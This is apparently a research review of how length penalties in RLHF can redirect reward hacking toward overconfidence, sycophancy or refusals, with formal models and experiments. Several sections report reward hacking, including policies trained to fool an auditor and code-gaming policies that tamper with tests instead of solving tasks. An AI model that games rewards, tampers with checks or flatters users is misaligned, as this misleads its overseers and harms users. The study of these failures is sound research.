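Researchers mostly judged these corrections by answer length and win rate. A correction can do well on both and still leave a policy that flatters the user more or sounds more confident. These features can shift because they correlate with length, or because length no longer accounts for most of the policy's KL divergence. A simplified policy with normally distributed features separates these two mechanisms.

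### When short answers sound more confident

Suppose that every answer has a length and a degree of confidence, each measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average for that prompt. Both are normally distributed, with correlation ρ. The reward model adds 3 points for each standard deviation of length and 1 point for each standard deviation of confidence. The optimal policy keeps the same spread and correlation, and its averages move by

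$$\text{length: } \frac{3+\rho}{\beta}, \qquad \text{confidence: } \frac{1+3\rho}{\beta}.$$

A reward for either feature therefore moves the other too, in proportion to their correlation.

Short answers may sound more confident because they have less room for caveats, so suppose ρ = −0.3, with β = 2. Under the original reward, length rises by 1.35 standard deviations and confidence by only 0.05. If a correction removes length from the reward, length instead falls by 0.15 and confidence rises by 0.50. Confidence rises more, even though its reward and β are unchanged, because the push towards longer, more hedged answers no longer holds it down.

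This is coupling, and it can happen even if the reward model doesn't reward confidence. If the reward for confidence were zero, the original reward would lower confidence by 0.45 and the corrected reward would leave it unchanged, so the difference would still be 0.45. Too strong a penalty adds to the effect. Subtracting 5 points per standard deviation of length, rather than 3, would raise confidence by 0.80. If longer answers were more confident, the correction would instead make the policy less confident.

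### When the correction frees part of the KL budget

If length and confidence are uncorrelated and β = 2, the original reward raises length by 1.5 standard deviations and confidence by 0.5. Removing length from the reward leaves the shift in confidence at 0.5. The KL divergence, which is half the sum of the squared shifts, falls from 1.25 nats to 0.125.

If training instead uses the same 1.25 nats as before, the whole shift is in confidence, which rises by 1.58 standard deviations, √10 (about 3.2) times as much as without the correction. Rescaling the reward has the same effect. Among the reference policy's answers, the original reward has a standard deviation of √10 and the corrected one has a standard deviation of 1, so dividing each by its standard deviation makes the weight on confidence 3.2 times as large in the corrected reward as in the original.

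Which case applies depends on the training setup. The table assumes uncorrelated features, since coupling can operate in every row.

| Training setup | What stays constant | Shift in confidence after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with unscaled rewards and a fixed β | β | Unchanged |
| DPO with a length penalty and a fixed β | β | Unchanged |
| PPO that adjusts β to hold a KL target | KL divergence | 3.2 times as large |
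| Best-of-n | KL divergence, which n determines | 3.2 times as large |
| GRPO that divides by the group's standard deviation | Spread of rewards within a prompt | 3.2 times as large |
| PPO that rescales rewards across a batch | Spread of rewards across prompts | Larger, but by less |

With best-of-16 sampling, for example, the top answer's score averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Picking that answer raises confidence by 0.56 under the original reward and by 1.77 under the corrected one.

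The increase is smaller with batch rescaling because differences between prompts also contribute to the spread. If these differences add as much variance as the original reward has within a prompt, the correction cuts the total variance from 20 to 11, and confidence moves only 1.35 times as far. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the spread, and therefore the effective β, also changes during training.

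The first two rows assume that training reaches the optimum. When β is as low as 0.001, the number of steps and the learning rate are more likely to determine how far the policy moves. Adam, the usual optimiser, also rescales gradients, so a smaller reward doesn't necessarily lead to smaller updates. Such runs may be closer to having a fixed limit on how far the policy moves than a fixed penalty per unit of movement.

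The effects of the two mechanisms can add up. In the coupled example, if the KL divergence were held at its original 1.03 nats, confidence would rise by 1.43 standard deviations with the correction, compared with 0.05 without it.

Some of the freed budget can go to quality, so freeing it isn't necessarily bad. Suppose the reward also gives 2 points per standard deviation of real quality, and quality is uncorrelated with the other features. At the same KL divergence, quality and confidence then both move 1.67 times as far with the correction as without it, so the answers get better as well as sounding surer.

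Removing length from the reward can increase the reward's variance. In an example by Lamparth and colleagues, longer answers tend to be less confident and lower in quality, so the reward for length partly cancelled the rewards for confidence and quality. Subtracting it raises the variance from 1.25 to 2.0. If training then rescaled the reward to a fixed variance, the weights on confidence and quality would each shrink by about a fifth.

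### What counts as substitution

*Reward Bias Substitution*, the paper by Lamparth and colleagues, gives these possibilities a formal definition. It starts with a list of features and a regression of the reward model's scores on all of them, using the audit distribution. The coefficient on length is the reward's reliance on length. A single-feature correction is any change that makes this coefficient smaller in size, and the standard version subtracts the coefficient times the length:

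$$R_{\text{corrected}} = R - g_{\text{length}} \times \text{length}.$$

In the illustration above, the correction reduces the coefficient for length from 3 to 0 and leaves the coefficient for confidence at 1. An audit for length bias on the same data is therefore guaranteed to pass.

Lamparth and colleagues compare the optimal policies before and after the correction, at the same β. They compute $\Delta_j$, the change in the average of off-target feature $j$, and $\Delta J$, the change in the average true reward. Only spurious features count towards $\Delta_j$. A feature is spurious if the average true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other listed features are held fixed.

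| True reward | No spurious off-target feature changes | At least one changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can happen because the correction was too large or because length carried real information about quality. To tell these apart, Lamparth and colleagues suggest applying only part of the correction, such as a quarter or a half. If some fraction beats the uncorrected policy, the full correction was too large. If none does, the correction was probably removing useful information about quality.

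The outcome can also depend on which audit data the developer used to estimate the correction. In one of their examples, the reward is a curved function of length, so its slope differs between short and long answers. When the audit answers match the reference policy's average length, the estimated slope is +1.0, and subtracting the length term lowers the true reward. When the audit answers are 1.5 standard deviations shorter than that, the estimated slope is −1.4, so the correction adds a bonus for length and the true reward rises. This is a practical concern because the reward curve that Zhao and colleagues estimated was also far from straight.

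### Four policies with identical audit scores

The paper's main theorem is that no score computed on the audit distribution can distinguish between success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection. The proof is an example with three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, but the reward model gives one point per unit of each feature. In the audit data, the features are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The correction removes length from the reward model's score, leaving confidence plus quality.

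By our calculation, the length correction raises the reward model's accuracy at picking the better of two random audit answers from 70% to 75%, and lowers the correlation between its scores and answer length from 0.58 to zero.

The proof then trains four policies with these same two rewards. Their reference policies differ only in how length correlates with confidence ($\Sigma_{12}$) and with quality ($\Sigma_{13}$). Confidence and quality are uncorrelated in all four. Under the original reward, the average quality of the optimal policy is $(1 + \Sigma_{13})/\beta$, because the reward for length also moves quality. Under the corrected reward it is $1/\beta$. The same calculation works for confidence, so the changes are

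$$\Delta_2 = -\frac{\Sigma_{12}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta J = -\frac{\Sigma_{13}}{\beta}.$$

The table uses β = 1. The proof allows any value of $\Sigma_{13}$ between 0 and 0.5 for the third policy, and 0.25 is one choice.

| Reference policy | $\Sigma_{12}$ | $\Sigma_{13}$ | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
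| C | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Removing the reward for length helps with policies A and B, where longer answers tend to be worse, but does harm with C and D, where longer answers tend to be better. All four cases have the same audit data, scores and true rewards for the audit answers, so their accuracy, win rate and correlation with length must also match. More test questions or a perfect answer key wouldn't help distinguish them, because they differ in answers that the audit doesn't contain.

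Lamparth and colleagues point out that a correction can change the size of the rewards, which acts like a change in β but does not affect accuracy or other measures that use only rankings. They therefore recommend reporting the spread of rewards before and after the correction, and they propose a version that restores the original spread. In the uncorrelated illustration with quality included, the ordinary correction at a fixed β would not affect confidence or quality. The spread-preserving version would raise both, so it would count as a success with side effects. A correction's category therefore depends partly on how developers scale the rewards.

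### What measuring the policy's own answers adds

Under the companion theorem, a developer can identify the outcome by training one policy on each of the two rewards, sampling answers from both, and comparing the averages of the true reward and of every spurious feature. The signs of the differences determine which cell in the table of outcomes applies.

This is true almost by definition, since those averages define the outcomes. It is useful in practice because it shows which measurements are missing from a typical evaluation. A length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval uses the policy's own answers, so it can stand in for the change in true reward, but it doesn't show whether confidence or flattery changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and testing each correction with two or more reference policies of different origins.

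Developers can use either best-of-n or a short reinforcement learning run for this test. The freed-budget illustration suggests that best-of-n could show confidence moving three times as far where PPO at a fixed β would show no change, so the test should match the training that developers plan to use.

The theorem also extends to DPO, because it requires only the policies before and after the correction. Lamparth and colleagues prove the impossibility result for corrections applied directly to DPO's implicit reward. They expect the same conclusion for length penalties like Park and colleagues', which change the loss and retrain the policy, but they don't give a separate proof.

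Measurements are noisy, so Lamparth and colleagues count a change only if it is larger than the sampling error. Tracking many features still produces false alarms. If none of ten independent features has changed and each has a 5% error rate, the chance that at least one appears to change is 40%. They accept these false alarms because they would rather flag too many substitutions than miss one.

Averages can also hide changes. If a policy becomes more confident when it is wrong and less confident when it is right, its average confidence may stay the same while its answers become much more misleading.

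### How far the impossibility result reaches

The proof depends on audit data that differ from the reference policy's own answers. If the audit used those answers and β were known, developers could estimate the average quality and confidence of both optimal policies without training them, by weighting each answer by $e^{R/\beta}$ so that high-scoring answers count for more. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this exception, but warn that the estimates become unreliable when the trained policy favours answers that the reference policy rarely produces.

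Reweighting reference answers works only while the trained policy stays close to the reference. With normally distributed features and a KL divergence of 1.25 nats, 10,000 reference answers give about as much information as 820 answers from the trained policy. At the 5.6 nats needed to double the length in the earlier normal case, the same 10,000 answers give less information than a single answer from the trained policy. Reweighting might catch a small side effect early in training, but once answers have doubled in length, we need to sample from the trained policy.

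Before training with a length penalty, developers can check the reference policy's answers to help predict which other features the penalty will shift. If shorter answers to the same prompt already sound more confident, the penalty will probably make responses sound more confident, at least at first.

Audit scores can also be informative without being decisive. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and others (2025) trained policies against ten reward models. The rank correlation between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Audit data can also reveal damage to the reward model itself, as it did when Bu and colleagues separated pairs in which the preferred response was longer from pairs in which it was shorter. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026)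 reports that other length corrections often involved the same trade-off on RewardBench.

### A fall in confidence also counts

The definition of "reward bias substitution" covers any change in a spurious off-target feature, in either direction, so it includes cases that few developers would describe as exchanging one bias for another. In the proof's example of substitution, policy C, the reward model had over-rewarded both length and confidence. The correction reduced both, with confidence falling by 0.5.

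The theorem would also hold under a stricter definition that counted only increases, which would be closer to what people worry about. Changing $\Sigma_{12}$ from 0.5 to −0.5 makes confidence rise by 0.5 for policies B and C and doesn't affect the changes in true reward.

True reward falls under policy C because longer answers were better and the policy no longer has an incentive to write them. Confidence doesn't cause the harm here either, since true reward in the example depends only on quality. A result in the "harmful substitution" cell shows that an off-target feature changed and that the answers got worse, but it takes further evidence to show that the first caused the second.

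### Which features to measure

A length correction can pass the test on three features and still shift a fourth that the test doesn't measure, so Lamparth and colleagues say that a good result shows only "no substitution within the measured panel".

Correcting several features at once brings reward models' preferences closer to people's, but a gap remains. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on rewritten answers that targeted length, jargon and vagueness together. The share of pairs in which the models favoured the wordier answer fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, compared with 33.7% for people. For jargon, it fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to people's 20.9%. Average scores on RewardBench dropped by only about 0.9%. But these results all come from audits of the reward models, and the joint correction left out flattery and lists, the other two features they studied. Fein and colleagues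 similarly combined corrections for length, answer position, uncertainty and confidence, and tested the combination on RewardBench2.

At a constant KL budget, each correction can push the remaining rewarded features further. Suppose a reward gives 3 points for length, 1 for jargon and 1 for flattery, all uncorrelated. Removing the length reward makes jargon and flattery move 2.3 times as far as they would with no correction. Removing the jargon reward as well makes flattery move 3.3 times as far as with no correction. If the reward model could detect real quality, some of the budget would go to improving it, so correcting several features at once is safer with an accurate reward model than with a poor one.

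Someone also has to decide which features are spurious, and that decision depends on which other features are listed. If the list includes the number of correct facts in an answer, length may be spurious, because the facts explain why longer answers are better. Otherwise, length predicts quality and counts as relevant. Lamparth and colleagues reply that anyone who corrects for a feature has already declared it spurious. This makes the categories usable, but people who think longer answers are better would disagree that length is spurious.

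Confidence is just as hard to classify, because sounding sure makes a correct answer better but a wrong one worse. If a length correction raises confidence and lowers the true reward, the result is an overcorrection if confidence counts as relevant to quality, or a harmful substitution if it counts as spurious.

The true reward may be no easier to agree on. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jafari Meimandi and others in which three psychiatrists rated the same mental-health responses using a shared rubric. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement, and interviews showed that some of the differences came from incompatible clinical frameworks. A length correction could therefore raise the true reward as rated by one psychiatrist and lower it as rated by another.

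## What experiments show about redirected drift

Lamparth and colleagues tested their theory by training a small chat model with a length penalty and measuring what else changed. The model's answers got shorter, but it got more trivia questions wrong and stated its answers with slightly more confidence. They read this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. A penalty that was too strong could also explain the results.

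### Twelve training runs with a length penalty

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 as the reward model. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens of an answer, so at λ = 8 a 250-token answer loses 20 points and a 150-token answer loses 12. They tried λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each.

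Training used a β of 0.02 and cut answers off at 256 tokens. Each run lasted 600 updates, with four sampled answers per prompt. On a single GPU, those settings imply one prompt per update, so each policy probably learned from only about 600 prompts.

After training, the policies answered 1,000 open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA and gave a probability that each answer was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers. The policies also answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. To measure sycophancy, the researchers had a simulated user challenge each policy's answers and counted how often the policy abandoned a correct one. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

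| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
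| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean the policy's confidence was uninformative.

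Training without a penalty didn't change accuracy or confidence, so RLHF alone didn't cause the damage at λ = 8. Rescaling the stated probabilities wouldn't repair the damage, because rescaling can't change accuracy or AUROC.

The policy's overconfidence grew mostly because its accuracy fell. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that increase and higher confidence for 0.04.

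The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain. With 1,000 questions, sampling error in one run's accuracy is less than two percentage points, so an interval from 0.29 to 0.52 must mostly reflect differences between seeds. By a rough calculation, the four runs had a standard deviation of about 12 points. Some may have lost little accuracy while others lost a great deal, which would suggest unstable training.

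Refusals could also have lowered the score, since "I don't know" is short and counts as wrong. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure refusals but consider them an unlikely explanation. The calibration error somewhat supports their view. If the policy was overconfident at every confidence level, the error equals average confidence minus accuracy, which puts accuracy at about 43% among answers that included a probability. Refusals without a probability would then explain only about two of the 15 points lost.

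### How much pressure there was to redirect

Without a penalty, average length had grown by only 12 tokens, or 6%, and the 256-token cap left little room for more. Such a small increase made this a poor setting for testing a correction for length drift.

The penalty at λ = 8 reduced average length to 22 tokens below its starting value. If lengths are roughly normally distributed, a 22-token shift in the average adds more than three times as much KL divergence as the unpenalised run's 12-token shift. The run with the stronger penalty therefore used more of its KL budget on length, so the rise in confidence can't have come from budget that the correction freed.

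The reward model didn't have much preference for length to remove, either. Suppose that length is uncorrelated with the other rewarded features and that training uses the same KL divergence before and after a correction. Removing length from the reward then makes the other features move further by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},$$

where ρ is the within-prompt correlation of reward with length. For the 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT in 2023, the factor is 1.44. For the 0.134 measured for this Skywork model on AlpacaEval, it is 1.01. (That correlation comes from a smaller Llama model's answers, so it may not be exact for this policy.) Perfectly removing the length bias should have redirected almost nothing.

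The same correlation suggests that the penalty was far too strong. If the lengths of answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 50 tokens, the reward model's scores for those answers would need a standard deviation of about 30 points for a λ of 8 to just cancel its preference for longer answers. With a smaller spread in scores, the policy gains by writing shorter answers than it did before training, and its answers did become shorter.

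Too strong a length penalty also weakens the pressure towards quality. At λ = 8, a 50-token difference in length changes the reward by 4 points. If the reward model's scores for the four answers differ by only a point or two, the shortest answer gets the highest reward almost regardless of its content. This might explain the loss of accuracy, though not why MMLU scores held up. Lack of space is an unlikely reason for the loss, because a trivia answer is only a few words long.

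The runs at λ = 4 are closer to a sensible correction because they kept answers near their starting length (188 tokens, compared with 192). Accuracy was 4 points lower than without a penalty and confidence 2 points higher, but both differences were within the noise. Lamparth and colleagues regard this as an early stage of the same shift, though four seeds were too few to confirm it. The results could equally mean that a penalty does little harm until it pushes answers below their natural length.

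### Where the extra confidence could have come from

A reward model that scores confident answers higher would push the policy toward sounding more confident. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including the one used in these runs, by adding the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

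But the policy already had that incentive at λ = 0, and its confidence didn't rise. Coupling explains the difference more easily. Caveats take up tokens, so a penalty on tokens removes caveats even if the reward for confidence stays the same. The experiment doesn't establish this, because stating a probability on a trivia question is different from hedging in a chat answer.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest a more direct check, which is to sample several answers to each prompt and test whether the reward rises with stated confidence when length is held constant. They haven't done this on the policies' own answers, but they cite a 2026 audit of the same reward model in which Zifan Wang and others rewrote answers without changing their length. In 10 of 17 cases, the reward model rewarded a feature that a language-model judge rated unfavourably, including a fabricated quotation and invented supporting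 details. The reward model therefore had other flaws for the policy to exploit, but those flaws were also present in the unpenalised runs, where accuracy stayed the same.

Lamparth and colleagues class the result at λ = 8 as harmful substitution, because confidence rose and accuracy fell. That classification requires confidence to be a spurious feature. But at λ = 0, the policy's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.72, so it helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This isn't decisive, since the AUROC compares answers to different questions, while the formal definition compares answers to the same question. Still, someone who counted confidence as relevant to quality would call the result an overcorrection.

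### Shorter answers that side with the user

The lack of a clear change in sycophancy may be due more to the small size of the experiment than to a flaw in the theory. Lamparth and colleagues found a modest link between length and sycophancy in 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to posts from r/AITA, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault.

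A language-model judge marked whether each answer endorsed the poster. After adjusting for the model and the post, endorsing answers were 124.5 characters shorter than the others (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). This makes sense, since telling people they did nothing wrong takes fewer words than explaining what they did wrong.

The link depends on how one measures endorsement. The models also gave a separate one-word verdict on each post, and answers were only 15 characters shorter when the model cleared the poster, a difference that could be due to chance. The two measures gave different results for 28% of answers.

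Even if the link is real, its effect in the GRPO runs would have been small. At four characters per token, the drop from 204 to 170 tokens is about 136 characters. If the lengths of answers to the same post have a standard deviation of 400 characters, shortening them all by 136 would raise the share of endorsing answers by about 2.5 percentage points. The intervals for sycophancy in the GRPO runs extended about six points on either side, more than twice that change. The sycophancy test also measured whether the model abandoned correct factual answers, which may have little to do with telling people what they want to hear about a quarrel.

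### Refusals after a length penalty

Features other than confidence might also shift. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) again applied Singhal and colleagues' PPO length penalty, this time to newer models (Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B). According to Lamparth and colleagues' account of that paper, the penalised policy's win rate still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was excessively cautious refusals.

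A policy that refuses too often expresses too little confidence, which in one respect is the opposite of the GRPO result. Both results fit the idea that a length penalty favours whatever is short. A plain assertion is shorter than a hedged one, and a refusal is shorter than an explanation or an attempt at a difficult task. The policy may adopt whichever one the reward model scores higher.

The evidence that the penalty caused the refusals is weak. Miao and colleagues gave examples of them but didn't compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty. Ordinary PPO might have produced just as many, but in longer responses that made them less noticeable.

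### When length and sycophancy rise together

In other experiments, length and sycophancy increased together. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two models against each other in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. A "hacker" policy learned to get high scores from a fixed reward model, while an "auditor" learned to recognise exploitative answers from the reward model's internal state. The hacker got more reward if it fooled the auditor.

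The researchers trained separate hackers on chat, on summarisation, and on coding tasks where a policy could tamper with the tests instead of solving the task. Then they tested each hacker on all three. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed each problem.

| Problem measured | Before RLHF | Hacker trained on sycophancy | Hacker trained on length | Hacker trained on code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
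| Sycophancy | 36.2 | 72.4 | 41.8 | 58.7 |
| Length bias | 8.1 | 35.2 | 52.3 | 31.4 |
| Code gaming | 4.2 | 28.3 | 22.6 | 61.3 |

Beigi and colleagues also mapped the reward model's internal states for exploitative answers. Sycophantic and overlong answers fell in almost the same region, while code gaming formed a separate cluster nearby. They suggest that flattery and wordiness both exploit features the reward model associates with helpfulness.

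The hackers' behaviour only partly matches the map. Training on length raised sycophancy by 5.6 points, while training on code gaming, whose cluster is farther from sycophancy, raised it by 22.5. If shared features were the main cause, length should have had the larger effect, although the map is a two-dimensional projection and can distort distances. A more general tendency to seek reward may explain the transfer better.

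In the second stage, Beigi and colleagues used a trained auditor to reduce the reward for suspicious answers during ordinary RLHF. An auditor trained only on length cut sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%, close to the 38.4% reached by one trained on sycophancy. An auditor trained only on sycophancy cut average length from 347 tokens to 178, compared with 162 for the one trained on length. The auditor trained on code gaming reduced both problems less.

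If length and sycophancy depend on the same features of the reward model, then correcting those features should reduce both, and the auditor seems to have done that. A per-token length penalty could instead shift the problem from length to sycophancy, because it leaves the shared features in the reward. A policy that had earned reward for looking helpful through wordiness could still earn it through brief flattery.

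Beigi and colleagues' comparison with ODIN comes close to testing whether correcting for length moves the problem elsewhere. ODIN, which separates length from quality inside the reward model, reduced sycophancy from 72.4% to 51.6%. If the researchers kept its length head unchanged for the sycophancy runs, correcting for length also reduced sycophancy. But the policy's helpfulness score fell from 76.8 to 63.4. A stronger KL penalty lowered both sycophancy and helpfulness too, so ODIN may have made training less effective overall.

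The r/AITA data suggest that shortening answers would make sycophancy slightly more common, but Beigi and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Their different measures may explain some of the disagreement. Sycophancy on the forum meant siding with someone in a quarrel, while Beigi and colleagues tested whether a model gave up a correct answer when a user disagreed. These two behaviors may not always change in the same direction.

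### Two published corrections under best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues also retested Huang and colleagues' calibration, which subtracts a length curve from the scores, and Fein and colleagues' probe, which removes a direction from the reward model's internal state. They used each of five reward models to select the highest-scoring of 64 answers to each prompt, with and without the corrections.

On AlpacaEval, calibration nearly removed the pooled correlation between reward and length, but the average size of the within-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. On GSM8K, the average size of the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.076 to 0.096. The remaining correlations were mostly negative on AlpacaEval and all positive on GSM8K, so the same correction overshot on AlpacaEval and added a preference for length on GSM8K.

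The next table shows how this affected the chosen answers. The AlpacaEval columns give length-adjusted win rates against the answers the same reward model picked without a correction, so 50% means no change. The GSM8K columns give the share of chosen answers that were correct.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, calibration | AlpacaEval, probe | GSM8K, uncorrected | GSM8K, calibration | GSM8K, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
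| DeBERTa | 50.4% | 54.4% | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 48.7% | 46.2% | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 50.1% | 51.5% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 48.2% | 51.7% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

The probe improved the chosen AlpacaEval answers for four of the five reward models. The gain was largest for DeBERTa, which initially had the strongest within-prompt preference for length. The probe did not improve the answers for the AllenAI model, which already scored longer chat answers slightly lower and so had no preference for length to remove.

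Calibration made little difference on AlpacaEval, where every win rate stayed within two points of 50%. The largest decline was 3.6 points in maths accuracy, for the AllenAI model. Lamparth and colleagues used a standard correction strength rather than tuning it to each reward model, whereas Huang and colleagues had reported better results on one benchmark with a stronger setting. Lamparth and colleagues also acknowledge that the length adjustment in the win rates can introduce small errors.

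These results support the claim that a correction can pass an audit and still fail to help when a policy is optimised against it. They aren't evidence of redirection, because the researchers didn't measure confidence, sycophancy or any other off-target feature of the chosen answers. Best-of-64 would be a good setting for measuring these features, since the chosen answers already exist. It also limits the KL divergence to about 3.2 nats with or without a correction, so any budget the correction frees should have its full effect. But with within-prompt correlations of about 0.1, the expected effect is again only about 1%.

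### What thirty papers left unmeasured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, many of them about length. None reported enough to show that its correction had removed a bias without shifting another.

In five of the 30 works, answers got worse by some measure in at least one setting. Lamparth and colleagues count two of these, the calibration and the probe, because of their own best-of-64 results. Another 12 works reported better answers from a trained policy or from best-of-n but didn't track a list of other features. The other 13 didn't measure whether the policy's answers had improved. None of the 30 measured confidence in the policy's own answers.

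The survey shows a gap in the evidence, not 30 cases of redirection. Some of those 12 corrections may have worked as intended. Lamparth and colleagues set the standard themselves, after most of the papers had appeared. The paper on the probe, which three of these researchers also wrote, failed the same standard.

Two studies cited by Lamparth and colleagues give some reason to expect redirection in general. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, a 2023 paper on image classifiers, found that suppressing one shortcut could strengthen a classifier's reliance on others. In a 2026 study by Africa and Mani, training a model to be consistent left it misaligned in other ways. Neither study involved a length penalty, so they make redirection more plausible but don't show how often it happens in RLHF.

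### Corrections that kept their benchmark scores

Several corrections did well by the usual measures. GR³ kept Qwen3-8B's chat answers near their starting length and scored at least as well as ordinary GRPO. DIR shortened answers while raising average benchmark accuracy. Most of DIR's gain came from trivia questions, the type on which the GRPO runs at λ = 8 had lost 15 points.

These results make it unlikely that every length correction greatly reduces a policy's factual accuracy. They also fit the λ = 4 runs, in which length stayed near its starting value and any harm was too small to detect. The most obvious damage tended to come from corrections that were strong or that started from a policy whose answers had not grown.

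The usual scores could still fail to reveal a shift in confidence. At λ = 8, MMLU accuracy was 0.62, slightly above its value before training. A developer who checked only MMLU and average length would have concluded that the penalty shortened answers without side effects. Win rates are a broader test, but a language-model judge may score confident answers higher, in which case a rise in confidence would look like an improvement. The published scores for GR³ and DIR don't show whether the policies became more confident, more flattering or more likely to refuse.

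### An experiment that could decide

A better test would start from a policy whose answers do grow longer during training. Li and colleagues' Qwen3-8B setup is one candidate, since its answers doubled in length under ordinary GRPO. The length cap would need to be high enough that few answers reached it. Before training, researchers would measure how strongly the reward model's scores rise with length and confidence among several answers to the same prompt.

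They would then train policies at several penalty strengths, some weaker and some stronger than the one that holds average length at its starting value. Comparing policies at the same KL divergence, as well as at the same β, would separate the two mechanisms. If a correction frees part of the KL budget, confidence should be higher in the penalised policy at matched KL, even when its average length hasn't changed. If coupling is the cause, confidence should stay near its starting value when length does, and rise as answers become shorter than they were at the start.

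Researchers could also train policies with a reward for brevity alone, the reverse of Singhal and colleagues' experiment, which rewarded only length. If those policies became as confident as policies trained with the reward model, at the same response length, the reward model's tendency to score confident answers higher wouldn't be needed to explain the change.

The measurements should include stated confidence, accuracy on open questions, refusals, list formatting, invented details and both kinds of sycophancy. Human judges should not know which policy produced each answer, and they should mark factual errors separately from their preferences. Otherwise, a confident wrong answer could win for the same reason it earned a high reward.

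Judging by the variation between seeds at λ = 0 and λ = 4, the experiment would need about 20 runs at each setting, many more than the first one, to reliably detect a 4-point fall in trivia accuracy. Researchers could then tell whether the small changes at λ = 4 were noise or the start of the larger changes at λ = 8.
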